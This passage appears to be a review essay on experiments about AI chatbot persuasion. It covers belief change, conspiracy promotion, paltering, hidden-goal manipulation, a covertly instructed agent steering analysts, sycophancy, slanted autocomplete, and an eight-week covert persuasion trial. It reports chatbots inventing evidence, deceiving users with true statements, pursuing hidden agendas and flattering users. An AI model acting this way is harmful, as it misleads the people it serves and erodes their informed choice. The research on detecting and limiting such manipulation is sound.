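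How people give from a small windfall may be a poor guide to what they would do with their own savings. The effect on giving had also disappeared when the researchers gave participants another £1 and asked again about four and a half months later.

### Do people argue back less with an AI?

A chatbot's persuasiveness depends on the user as well as on what the AI writes. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Half thought they were talking to an AI and half to a person. In fact, an AI wrote the replies for both groups and always argued against the participant's first opinion.

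People who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less, and it persuaded them more. When Tomaino and his colleague Jung asked people why, many said an AI's position was fixed in advance or that it couldn't hold an opinion. Either belief gives people little reason to try to change its mind. But working out a reply is also how people find flaws in an argument, so those who don't argue back may miss them.

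This can't easily explain the AI's lead over the debaters, because nobody in that contest knew whether their partner was an AI. The lead might be larger among ordinary chatbot users, who do know, since knowing makes people less guarded. But people are less receptive when they distrust a particular chatbot. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about a mistaken belief they held about economic policy. A short warning that the chatbot was biased against their side made it less persuasive.

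### Why these effects are persuasion rather than conditioning

A single conversation can produce these effects, whereas conditioning usually takes repetition. A stronger reason to call them persuasion rather than conditioning is that participants got the same pay whichever way they answered, so the experiments didn't reward them for adopting the new opinion.

A chatbot might still reward people during the conversation by responding warmly each time they concede a point, much as Greenspoon murmured "mm-hmm" after plural nouns, but this can't account for most of the persuasive effect. In the 2025 study by Hackenburg and colleagues, conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message, so the message alone had about two-thirds of a conversation's effect. A written message can't respond to its reader, so it can't reinforce what they say. The remaining third could come from warmth,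 but it could equally come from answering people's objections or from the conversation's greater length.

The evidence about facts also favours persuasion over approval or friendliness as the explanation. Taking away the chatbot's facts halved its effect in Canada, and a small model trained to pick persuasive replies made more claims.

The effects more likely faded because people forgot the arguments or heard opposing ones than because of extinction, since there was no reward to withdraw.

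This can be harmful even if it counts as persuasion, because it's hard to check 37 claims in 15 minutes, particularly when some are false. How readily chatbots will argue for false claims and how often people have such conversations outside paid studies are separate questions.

The petitions are the least clear case. Making someone imagine how much they would regret not signing gives them little new information, and some people would call it pressure. It still isn't conditioning, because nothing rewarded people for signing and they only had to do it once. It would become conditioning only if the chatbot made signing pleasant enough that people came back to sign more.

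## Can chatbots mislead or manipulate their users?

In political experiments, the most persuasive chatbots tended to be the least accurate. Researchers have also told chatbots to argue for claims that are almost certainly false, or to use tactics such as guilt and fear. The results suggest that a chatbot told to mislead people can do so about as well as it can correct them. There is much less evidence that manipulative tactics make a one-sided argument any more persuasive.

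### Arguing for conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (2026), Costello, Pelrine and colleagues asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. A chatbot then argued for or against the theory. Before and after the conversation, people rated their confidence in the theory from 0 to 100. Fact-checking software later classified 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true.

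The team ran four experiments. The first used a version of GPT-4o with almost all its safeguards removed, and the second used the ordinary version. In the third, the researchers told the ordinary version to use only accurate arguments. The fourth compared four newer models, which had explicit permission to invent evidence.

| Chatbot | Change in belief after arguing for the theory (points) | Change in belief after arguing against it (points) | False claims when arguing for it |
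|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o without safeguards | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% |
| Ordinary GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o told to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 40.7% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88.6% |

One participant thought it 49% likely that the government was using aircraft trails to control people's behaviour. Ordinary GPT-4o supplied made-up evidence for this, and the participant's confidence rose to 99%.

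The experiments had no control group because similar earlier experiments had found almost no change in people who talked to the chatbot about something else. Comparing the two groups doesn't require a control group, since the researchers assigned people to them at random. With the safeguards removed, the two groups moved about 26 points apart.

The 13.6-point rise equals 1.19 standard deviations, which is large only because participants had all picked a theory they were unsure about and so gave similar first ratings. Firm believers and firm sceptics might also be harder to persuade.

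The averages don't show how differently the two chatbots changed people's minds. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against their theory moved at least 40 points towards the chatbot's side, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it. The misleading chatbot persuaded many people that the theory might have some merit, while the honest one persuaded fewer people to largely abandon it.

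People in the first experiment also rated the misleading chatbot's arguments as stronger (4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the other chatbot) and its information as newer to them. They found it more collaborative, perhaps because it supported something they already half suspected. They rated the two chatbots as about equally unbiased. Users therefore can't count on a misleading chatbot making a bad impression.

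### Can the damage be undone?

The researchers then told people that the chatbot had misled them, and a second conversation corrected its false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, leaving people 5.8 points less convinced than at the start. The participant worried about aircraft trails ended at 10%.

This is encouraging, but the conditions were about as favourable as they could be. The correction came straight away, addressed the specific claims the person had just heard, and began with an admission of deceit. The experiment doesn't show how well a correction would work for someone misled at home, who would have to come across it by chance, possibly months later and after repeating the story to friends.

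People were also more cautious in public than in private. In the fourth experiment, they wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation, and said how likely they were to share it. The share who would publish a post supporting the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points among people who heard the case against it. It rose by less than 9 points among those who heard the case for it from Claude or Grok, and neither increase was statistically significant. Nobody published anything, but Costello and colleagues suggest that people may hesitate to share a claim that could turn out to be false and damage their reputation.

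### Misleading people with true statements

Telling GPT-4o to be accurate cut its ability to promote conspiracy theories by roughly two-thirds and left its ability to debunk them about the same. Part of the drop came from conversations where the chatbot was told to promote a theory but never argued for it. This happened in 15% of the conversations assigned to promote a theory, often because the chatbot started listing accurate facts and ended up arguing against the theory. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in these conversations.

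When the chatbot did argue for the theory, it still had 64% of the effect that ordinary GPT-4o had without the accuracy instruction. It persuaded people by paltering, which means using true statements to create a false impression. For example, a chatbot could accurately report that a government once ran secret experiments on its citizens, and leave out that nothing connects those experiments to aircraft trails. Even without that instruction, most of GPT-4o's claims in favour of conspiracy theories were accurate. In the second experiment, the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims still raised belief by 11.5 points.

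Checking each claim separately is therefore not enough to catch a misleading argument. Paltering is also hard to classify as either persuasion or manipulation, because the user can inspect every statement and find nothing wrong. It seems best to call it manipulation when someone has told the chatbot to create a false belief, since the aim is still to deceive.

The fourth experiment included one more model, GPT-5.2, which mostly wouldn't promote conspiracy theories even with permission to lie. When assigned to argue for a theory, it did so in only 21% of conversations. It argued against the theory in 62.5% and refused in 15.6%. People assigned to hear the case for their theory from GPT-5.2 ended up 14 points less convinced of it.

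Claude, Gemini and Grok followed the instruction in 88% to 97% of conversations. All four were among the most advanced models at the time, so the difference probably comes from how companies trained them rather than how capable they were.

### Do manipulative tactics work?

A chatbot can also try to bypass people's reasoning with emotional pressure. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour and colleagues (2025) had 233 people make financial decisions, such as what to buy, or emotional ones, such as how to handle a conflict, with one of three randomly assigned chatbots. One chatbot was neutral. The second had a hidden aim of steering people towards a harmful option, and the third had the same aim plus a set of psychological tactics.

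In the financial decisions, about 60% of people who talked to either manipulative chatbot moved towards the harmful option, compared with 36% of those who talked to the neutral one. In the emotional decisions, the figures were about 42% and 13%. Chance is unlikely to explain gaps this large. But if participants were split evenly, only about 78 people talked to each chatbot, so the margin of error on each gap is well over 10 points either way. The study is therefore decent evidence that a hidden aim can matter, but it gives only a rough idea of how much. It provides almost no evidence on whether the tactics helped, because a real difference of 10 points between the two manipulative chatbots could easily have gone unnoticed.

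Google DeepMind tested the same question on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, describe nine experiments with the company's Gemini 3 Pro, covering public policy, investments and health supplements. Each experiment had three groups:

- **Tactics.** The chatbot had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to favour a risky fund, and instructions to use manipulative tactics.
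- **Goal only.** The chatbot had the same kind of hidden goal, but the researchers told it not to deceive people or make things up.
- **No chatbot.** People turned over cards with one-sided arguments.

The researchers looked for eight tactics: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, disparaging other groups, making people doubt their surroundings, making them doubt their own perception, false promises, pressure to conform, and false urgency. Another language model searched the policy conversations and found at least one of these tactics in 30.3% of replies from the chatbot told to use them, and in 8.8% of replies from the chatbot that had only a hidden goal and no instructions to use them.

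Using a tactic more often didn't reliably make it work. On public policy, both chatbots changed more minds than the cards did and got more people to agree to sign a petition, but they did not differ significantly from each other. On investments, the chatbot with tactics was better at strengthening a view people already leaned towards, but no better at reversing a view or at getting people to stake their own bonus. On health, the chatbot with tactics reversed more people's preferences than the other chatbot or the cards did.

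People were less likely to change their beliefs in conversations where the chatbot appealed to guilt or fear, and more likely in those where it disparaged other groups or cast doubt on the person's surroundings. These are only correlations. A chatbot might appeal to guilt mainly when someone is resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it helped a little.

Several features of the experiments make it hard to isolate the effect of manipulation. The chatbots' advantage over the cards could come from being able to answer questions, which isn't manipulation. On health, the cards were reviews by other people and were unusually persuasive, which may be why the chatbots seemed weaker there. Most replies from the chatbot told to use tactics contained none, so the comparison with the other chatbot may understate what a more persistent manipulator could do. None of the experiments involved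 a chatbot that users had known for months and trusted.

Still, the pattern agrees with Sabour's result, in which adding tactics to a hidden aim made no visible difference. Companion apps that pleaded with users not to leave kept them chatting longer, but delaying someone for a minute is easier than changing what they want. For opinions and purchases, most of the influence seems to come from choosing which arguments to give people.

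### When experts adopt the chatbot's choices

A chatbot can have a strong influence without lying or applying pressure. *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, by Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin of Anthropic and its fellows programme, studied 50 professionals trained in working out causes from data. Each spent about an hour using Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs code, to analyse whether an advisory programme had helped members of a fictional farming co-operative. They then recommended either expanding or ending the programme.

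The analysis involved four choices with no right answer, such as whether to count every farm equally or give larger farms more weight. For each choice, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour, and the agent received hidden instructions to make the best honest case for it. A fifth coin flip did the same for the final recommendation.

Cornelißen (2026) reports in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* that people chose the agent's option 86% of the time on the four analytical choices. Chance would give 50%, because a coin flip picked the option. The agent's support raised a typical option's share from about 14%, when the agent opposed it, to 86%. When someone had already taken a side and the agent argued for the other, they switched in 60% of cases.

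The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller, at 17 points, and could have been due to chance (p = 0.069). However, the coin flips for the four earlier choices correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. The earlier choices may therefore have largely determined the final recommendation. This part of the analysis was exploratory and used only 50 people, so the 82% figure needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

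In *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds*, Wright (2026) reports that most people did not acknowledge the agent's influence. When they explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. Just over half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. Six people worked out that the study was about AI's influence on decisions, but none suspected the coin flips.

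Wright says the participants were presenting Claude's analysis as their own, apparently without realising it. This claim goes further than the results. An analyst who is asked why every farm counted equally will naturally give a reason, and may not think it matters who suggested it. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether people were persuaded or just went along. They also found that people remembered most of their decisions accurately.

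Following the agent was also quite reasonable. Both options were defensible, so an analyst lost little by accepting either, and arguing would have taken time. In 77% of the decisions, the agent gave its view before the person had taken a position, and many people probably hadn't formed one yet. The participants knew the statistical methods but were new to the subject of farming, and nearly a third had at most two years' experience as analysts. A specialist with a strong view about farm productivity might have followed the agent less often.

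More troublingly, an agent that the researchers hadn't told to favour anything chose the same five options in 91% of runs. If thousands of analysts use the same agent and mostly accept its suggestions, their reports will tend to agree, and a reader could mistake them for independent judgements. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) presents the study as a test of whether experts still make the decisions that matter.

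Whether this counts as manipulation depends on the definition. The agent gave honest reasons that people could inspect and reject, which is persuasion in the narrow sense. But it rarely explained why a competent analyst might choose the other option, much like the surgeon who quotes only the survival rate. Its instructions to take a side were also secret, which would count as manipulation under a definition based on hidden influence, at least by the researchers who wrote them.

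### Misleading people by accident

A chatbot can mislead users without anyone intending it to. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) describes five experiments in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose questions that the AI would get wrong. People with access to the AI almost stopped saying they didn't know. They answered correctly about a third as often as people without access, but were nearly twice as confident.

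The AI's advice was deliberately wrong, so these figures don't measure how often chatbots mislead people in general. They do show that people often fail to notice when a fluent answer is wrong, and that seeing the answer is enough to mislead them, even if they didn't ask for it.

Anthropic searched about 1.5 million conversations with its chatbot, Claude, from one week in December 2025 for signs that users were being misled. Software found that about one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, for example because Claude confirmed a delusion or made up information. The most common cause was sycophancy. Anthropic says these users weren't "passively manipulated", since they typically asked Claude what to think or do and accepted the answer with little resistance.

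The study measured potential for harm, mostly without evidence of what happened to people afterwards. In a separate set of conversations that users had chosen to rate, the potentially harmful ones got more thumbs-up than average. Ratings dropped below average when people seemed to have acted on Claude's advice about values or on a message it had drafted. But people who seemed to have adopted a false belief and acted on it still rated the conversations highly. A company that trained its chatbot on such ratings would get no warning that these people had been misled.

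### What would break European law?

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans some kinds of manipulation outright. To show that a chatbot had broken the main rule, a regulator would need to establish four things:

1. The chatbot used subliminal techniques that people aren't conscious of, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
2. The aim or effect was to materially distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
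3. As a result, they made a decision they wouldn't otherwise have made.
4. The decision caused significant harm to them or someone else, or was reasonably likely to.

A second rule covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. It requires distorted behaviour and significant harm, but not a deceptive technique.

A company that told its chatbot to promote conspiracy theories with invented evidence would probably meet the first condition. The others would be harder to establish, because Costello and colleagues measured beliefs, whereas the law is about decisions and the harm that follows from them. A regulator would have a stronger case if, for example, the chatbot invented evidence against a medicine and people stopped taking it. The agent in Anthropic's study might not meet the first condition, because its arguments were honest.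 A companion app that delays someone's goodbye by 80 seconds would almost certainly not meet the last.

Akbulut and colleagues note that the law defines manipulation mainly by its harmful outcomes, while their experiments also count attempts. They couldn't have tested for significant harm because causing it would be unethical. This leaves regulators with a gap in the evidence. Experiments can show that a chatbot changes decisions on average, but only when the stakes are small. Real cases can involve higher stakes, but they have no control group to show what the person would otherwise have done. Company records could help fill the gap, particularly a system prompt that sets a hidden goal, or an internal test comparing what users did with and without that prompt.

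### What protects people?

The accuracy instruction is the best-tested protection, and it leaves honest persuasion largely intact. But whoever runs the chatbot has to include it, and someone who wants to spread a conspiracy theory won't. Training a model to resist such requests, as GPT-5.2 did, protects people even when the person writing the instructions is dishonest. However, the first of Costello's experiments used a model whose safeguards had been removed by further training, so a determined propagandist with the right access could remove them too.

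Making users more suspicious is a cruder solution. The bias warning that DiGiuseppe and Robison tested made ChatGPT less persuasive, but ChatGPT was correcting mistaken beliefs, so the warning made people less receptive to accurate information. Requarth (2026), in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence*, cites research in which warning people about a biased AI didn't help them avoid its effects. These findings are compatible, because a warning can make someone trust a chatbot less overall without helping them tell its good arguments from its bad ones.

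Giving people a reason to be careful helps somewhat more. When Marcoccia and colleagues rewarded right answers and penalised wrong ones, people asked for the AI's advice less often, followed it less and answered more accurately. They also said "I don't know" more often, though still far less than people who had no AI. Most decisions already carry some penalty for being wrong, but it often comes too late to make people check a chatbot's answer.

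Experience with AI may also help people resist persuasion. In Costello's experiments, frequent AI users were harder to persuade in either direction, while people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade. Political views, age and religion made no reliable difference. Nobody assigned people to use AI more, so frequent users may have been harder to persuade to begin with.

For expert work, Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could present the best case for each option, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. Cornelißen adds that users can do much of this themselves by writing down which way they lean before asking, then requesting the strongest argument for the other side. Researchers could easily test the first step by repeating the farming study and asking half the analysts to record their own choices first. If those analysts followed the coin flips much less than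 86% of the time, it would be worth recommending that anyone using an agent for similar work spend a minute writing down their own choice first.

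## How much do chatbots shift views in ordinary use?

The analysts in the farming study were trying to finish a job, and the agent's preferences came along with its help, though they hadn't asked to hear an argument. Much of chatbots' influence in daily life could work this way, while people write emails, look things up or choose headphones. Experiments that imitate such situations mostly find small effects. In the largest experiment, eight weeks of arguments slipped into everyday chats moved people's views about a tenth as far as one open conversation did.

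### Writing assistants with an opinion

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a post of at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. One group wrote alone. The other two had an assistant, built on the early language model GPT-3, that suggested how to continue whenever they paused. The researchers secretly instructed the assistant to argue for social media in one group and against it in the other.

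People with an assistant wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, but they were still about twice as likely as people who wrote alone to argue the assistant's side in any given sentence. In a survey straight afterwards, 45% of those whose assistant favoured social media said it was good for society, compared with 35% of those who wrote alone. The favourable assistant moved opinions by 0.22 standard deviations and the critical one by 0.19. Few people noticed the slant. Even when the suggestions contradicted their own view, more than half called them balanced and reasonable.

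The researchers had made the assistant extremely one-sided to find out what was possible, and they had no record of what people thought beforehand. A later study by Sterling Williams-Ceci and several of the same researchers included two experiments, with 2,582 participants in total (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*). In the first, people wrote about standardised testing in schools, and an assistant that favoured testing shifted their views by nearly half a point on a five-point scale. Another group read the assistant's arguments as a list, then wrote without help, and shifted less. For the second experiment, the researchers recorded opinions on the death penalty, fracking and two other topics weeks beforehand. People who used the assistant moved away from their earlier opinions, while the control group didn't.

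The result for the list suggests that information alone doesn't explain the effect, although people can skim a list, whereas suggestions keep appearing in the middle of their own sentences. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests that writers with an assistant stop searching their memory for ideas and instead judge and elaborate on the ones on the screen. Another possibility is that people infer what they think from what they have just written. About 30% of the people in Williams-Ceci's first experiment accepted no suggestions and still shifted, which counts against the second explanation unless the suggestions also influenced what they typed themselves.

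Telling people about the bias made no difference, whether the warning came before or after they wrote. By contrast, the warning DiGiuseppe and Robison tested made ChatGPT less persuasive. Perhaps people are wary of a chatbot that is plainly arguing with them but don't see a half-finished sentence as an argument.

Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies of writing assistants, calls this "the subtlest of manipulations" in Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. It is manipulation if a company builds in the slant on purpose, because the influence is hidden. An accidental slant would count only under definitions that don't require intent, such as El-Sayed's. Neither is conditioning, because nothing rewards the user for holding the opinion, though the typing saved by accepting a suggestion may well reinforce pressing the tab key.

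### Summaries of history and product reviews

A chatbot's writing may favor one political side even when nobody tells it to. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions* (Shu, Karell and colleagues, 2026), 1,912 Americans read about two events: the Seattle general strike of 1919, and student protests in 1968 that led universities to set up ethnic studies departments. They read either Wikipedia's account or one by GPT-4o, then answered questions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, on a scale from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

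The average was 3.47 after Wikipedia and 3.57 after GPT-4o's ordinary summary, a difference of 0.14 SD. It was 3.67 when the researchers told GPT-4o to frame the events in a liberal way and 3.36 when they told it to frame them in a conservative way. All the versions were factual, so the difference came from framing and emphasis.

Shu and colleagues attribute the gap between GPT-4o's readers and Wikipedia's to GPT-4o, which also framed a range of similar events in a liberal way. Readers' answers alone would look the same if Wikipedia leaned slightly conservative. The researchers also chose events that few people know about. Karell told Dolan (2026), in *Relying on AI chatbots for historical facts can influence your political beliefs*, that they would probably have found nothing if they had asked about the attacks of 11 September 2001. Karell also calls the effects modest and thinks they might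 accumulate over many uses, but nobody has tested this for history summaries.

Slanted summaries can affect shopping too, though the headline figure exaggerates how much. UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?* reports that 84% of people who read a chatbot's summary of a product review said they would buy the product, compared with 52% of those who read the original review. The article calls this "32% more likely", but the gap is 32 percentage points, a relative increase of 62%. More importantly, the test had only 70 participants, and the researchers had picked summaries that drastically changed a review's tone, for example from negative to positive.

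Such reversals were rare in the underlying research. For *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics. Between 1.4% and 2.2% of the summaries turned a negative review into a positive one. The most common change was from positive to neutral, which would presumably discourage buyers. It happened in 6% to 7% of the summaries by three of the models and 21% of those by the fourth.

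If a reversal adds 32 percentage points to the share of people who would buy, and 2% of summaries contain one, summaries would add about 0.6 points on average, before subtracting the sales lost when a summary makes a good product sound dull. This estimate is rough because the models were small or old, and another language model judged the tone of each text.

### Eight weeks of covert arguments

All of these experiments measured opinions after a single session on a topic the researchers chose. People who use a chatbot on their own may never mention the policy someone wants to sway them on, and a chatbot that keeps raising it will look odd. In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments, and this soon made the news. A company that wanted to steer its users would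 have to be subtler. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested a subtler approach in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*.

They built their own chatbot service, with web search, voice and a phone app, and let people choose between two commercial models, DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5. They recruited registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. People who already used another chatbot could bring across a document that described their preferences. For four weeks, the researchers paid participants to do tasks such as planning a trip, so that they would get used to the service and come to trust it. They then randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups for the next eight weeks:

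- The covert group (1,422 people) had a chatbot with secret instructions to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone with no conditions.
- The control group (1,106 people) had the ordinary chatbot.
- The overt group (632 people) also had the ordinary chatbot, followed by one conversation at the end in which a chatbot argued at length against their view of basic income.

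The covert chatbot could raise basic income at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally. For instance, it might tell someone who asked how to budget after losing a job that a basic income would help people in that position, or that it would be a waste of money. The researchers paid everyone $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations.

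After five weeks, the chatbot had mentioned basic income to only a third of the covert group, although it should have been an easy topic for persuasion. Few Americans have firm views on it, politicians in both main parties have endorsed similar ideas, and it is relevant to many conversations about work, money and AI. The researchers then added an economics story to the daily news digest and suggested economic topics on the home page for all three groups, which raised the final share to 60%. At the earlier pace, reaching that many people would have taken another 11 weeks.

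### The effect on people's views

At the end, 2,566 people answered three questions about basic income. The overt group answered again after its conversation.

| What the estimate measures | Shift towards the chatbot's side (SD) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Being in the covert group for eight weeks | 0.034 | 0.00 to 0.07 |
| Hearing the covert chatbot argue its side at least once | 0.068 | 0.00 to 0.14 |
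| Having one overt conversation | 0.36 | 0.31 to 0.41 |

The first figure averages over everyone in the covert group, including those the chatbot never reached. The second corrects for this in the same way as the tram example, and is about twice as large because being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its side by only 51 percentage points. (This is less than 60%, partly because the chatbot sometimes mentioned basic income without taking its side.)

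Velez and colleagues also estimated how the results would affect a vote on paying every adult $1,500 a month. The overt conversation would move 21% of voters to the chatbot's side, while eight weeks with the covert chatbot would move about 1%, too little to distinguish from zero.

The comparison is slightly biased against the covert chatbot. The researchers measured the effect of the overt conversation immediately, while someone in the covert group might have heard the argument a month before the survey. About a quarter of respondents had a conversation in the 24 hours before the survey that offered an opening to bring up basic income. Among them, the estimated effect of hearing the argument was 0.14 SD. These people selected themselves by what they talked about, and the researchers hadn't planned the analysis, so the result only hints that people's views may shift a little when the chatbot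 makes its argument and then drift back.

### Do small doses add up?

People who worry that chatbots condition our politics usually have a cumulative effect in mind. One remark about basic income does little, but after a hundred a user might take the idea for granted. Conditioning usually grows with repetition, so if the covert chatbot was conditioning people, its effect should have risen over the eight weeks and been larger in those who heard more such remarks.

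In seven weekly surveys, the estimated effects ranged from −0.020 to 0.023 SD, with no clear upward trend. To study exposure, the researchers replayed each person's chats from the first four weeks with the covert instructions switched on, counted how often the chatbot would have raised basic income, and divided people into thirds by that count. The top third later had an average of 1.87 persuasive conversations, compared with 0.78 for the bottom third, but the chatbot was no more effective with the top third.

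This is evidence against the idea that a few stray remarks add up quickly, and against any theory of cumulative conditioning that predicts a visible effect within two months. But a slower or weaker build-up could easily have gone undetected.

One reason is that participants had few persuasive conversations. The most exposed third had only about one more in eight weeks than the least exposed third, so the experiment can't show what thirty would do. By the fifth week, two-thirds of the covert group hadn't heard about basic income from the chatbot. The weekly estimates were also too imprecise to detect growth on this scale. Their margin of error was 0.03 to 0.04 SD either way, enough to hide a steady rise from zero to 0.034 SD. The estimate of how the effect varied with exposure is imprecise too. Its confidence interval includes an extra 0.038 SD among people whose predicted exposure was one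 standard deviation above average, which would more than double the effect.

The experiment also wasn't set up to condition anyone. The chatbot gave reasons, but its instructions didn't tell it to reward users who came to agree with them, which operant conditioning would require. Classical conditioning fits slightly better, because the name of a policy appeared alongside a helpful answer, much as Staats and Staats paired words with pleasant ones. But most people saw at most one or two such pairings. For the majority of the covert group, who initially favoured basic income, the pleasant association would also have worked against the chatbot's argument.

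A separate test by the same team suggests how these effects fade. Before the main experiment, the researchers randomly assigned users to either a chatbot that argued social media was good for mental health or one that gave a balanced account. They then paid people to discuss the subject. The first group's views were 0.17 SD more favourable at the time, 0.10 SD three weeks later, and 0.03 SD after about nine weeks, which was no longer significant. One belief lasted longer than the rest. Eight weeks after the first survey, people who had heard the favourable case were still about 0.1 SD less inclined to think scientists agree that social media is harmful. They may have forgotten the arguments but remembered the claim about what scientists think.

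A better test of accumulation would randomly assign how often people hear an argument. Researchers could set one chatbot to raise an argument for a policy three times in two months and another to raise it thirty times, in the same kinds of conversation. They would then stop the mentions and keep asking people for their views. If repetition builds an attitude, the group that heard the argument thirty times should shift further. If each mention works separately and soon fades, any difference between the groups' views should depend mainly on how recently each group last heard the argument.

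### Could a determined company do better?

Velez and colleagues say that some of their design choices made covert persuasion easier than it would normally be. They chose an issue on which people should be easy to persuade, paid participants to keep chatting, and added features that steered conversations towards economics. They expect even smaller effects on a polarised issue or in a prominent election.

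Other features of the experiment made it harder for the chatbot to shift views. Its instructions were deliberately restrained and added only a paragraph to the system prompt, whereas a company could train its model to persuade or feed it slanted sources. Participants had used the chatbot for only four weeks, and the researchers had told them at the outset that they might come across persuasive information. The researchers planned to survey participants again four weeks later but dropped this after seeing how small the effect was, so the experiment can't show whether it lasted.

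The first set of limitations suggests that chatbots with a hidden agenda would have even less effect on most political issues than this one did. The second set means that the experiment doesn't show the most a more aggressive company could achieve. The participants were also unusual. The researchers emailed nearly five million voters, and fewer than one in a thousand enrolled.

A more aggressive chatbot would be easier to detect. Even the restrained one made people 0.13 SD more likely to feel that the service was trying to persuade them, and 0.11 SD less inclined to keep using it. Velez and colleagues conclude that covert persuasion has a commercial cost. This is plausible, but the covert group trusted the service about as much as the other groups and sent about as many messages. Participants were paid to chat, so we can't tell whether real customers would have left.

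### Does it matter how well the chatbot knows its user?

Commercial chatbots can remember what users told them months ago, and people might give more weight to advice from something that seems to know them. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) tested this on relationship advice rather than politics. For five consecutive days, 992 people had a daily 15- to 20-minute conversation with a chatbot about subjects such as setting boundaries or showing appreciation. One group's chatbot remembered the previous days' conversations, another's had a summary of a long questionnaire they had filled in beforehand, and the third's had no information about them.

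Most of the changes over the week occurred in all three groups. People felt closer to the chatbot each day, and rated it more competent and more useful. They also said they were more likely to take its advice. Personalisation did not speed up the growth in closeness, perceived competence or perceived usefulness.

At first, personalisation made people less receptive. After the first conversation, both groups with personalised chatbots reported taking up less advice than the third group (by 0.35 SD and 0.41 SD), though the gap later narrowed for those whose chatbot had the questionnaire. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that a chatbot seems presumptuous when it acts as if it knows someone it has just met. But the chatbot with a memory had no earlier conversations to draw on that first day, so its instructions for how to personalise may have put people off, rather than any information it had about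 them.

The researchers also asked people to judge a chatbot's ideas for unusual uses of a household object, some of which were impossible. The personalised groups accepted no more of the impossible ideas than the third group. People whose chatbot had a memory accepted more of the plausible ones, but this result came from an exploratory analysis and could be due to chance.

These findings agree with the political experiments, in which information about the user barely increased persuasion. They also suggest that familiarity matters more than personal data. Velez's experiment weakly supports this. The covert chatbot moved people who had trusted the service beforehand by 0.060 SD and those who hadn't by 0.021 SD, but chance could easily explain the difference.

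However, all three groups in Akbulut's study talked to a chatbot, so the changes over the week have no proper comparison. People may have rated the conversations more highly because they were getting better at them, or because those who agree to five days of paid chats want them to go well. The same problem affects the most worrying result, which is that after five days people in two of the groups said they felt less comfortable asking friends, acquaintances and experts for advice. If a chatbot makes people consult each other less, it would gain influence because they would have fewer other sources of advice. A fourth group that wrote about the same subjects in a diary would help to show whether chatbots have this effect. The study also lasted only five days, while someone might use the same chatbot for years.

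### Where is the effect on elections?

*Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) argues that if superhuman persuasion worked outside the laboratory, we should have seen it by now, because every campaign and intelligence agency can use the kind of model that beat the champion debaters. Tadepalli reports that campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated ads in the 2026 US midterm elections, and that Republicans, who did about 90% of this spending, lost heavily. A late swing caused by the ads should have helped Republicans beat their polls, but polls in key races had underestimated the Democrats by about four points.

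Election results are weak evidence about this, because nobody knows what would have happened without the ads. Suppose the ads gained Republicans half a point, and something else, such as pollsters reaching too few Democrats, shifted the gap by 4.5 points the other way. The polls would be wrong by the same four points. Half a point could decide a close race but would not be visible in the totals. If the ads had worked early in the campaign, the polls would already have included their effect. Parties also tend to spend more when they are in trouble, which makes spending look useless even when it helps.

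An AI-generated ad can't answer a voter's objections, so its failure would be weak evidence about conversations with chatbots.

Text messages are more like the experiments. Tadepalli cites one campaign that used chatbots to text voters and reported that 1.7% of them replied. Of those who replied, 10% to 20% stayed engaged for an hour or more. Out of 100,000 voters, that would be 1,700 replies and 170 to 340 long conversations. This is direct evidence that voters' attention is hard to get, although it comes from a single campaign. To know whether the chatbots did badly, we would need the reply rate for human volunteers. The figures also don't measure whether the chatbots changed the minds of the people who replied.

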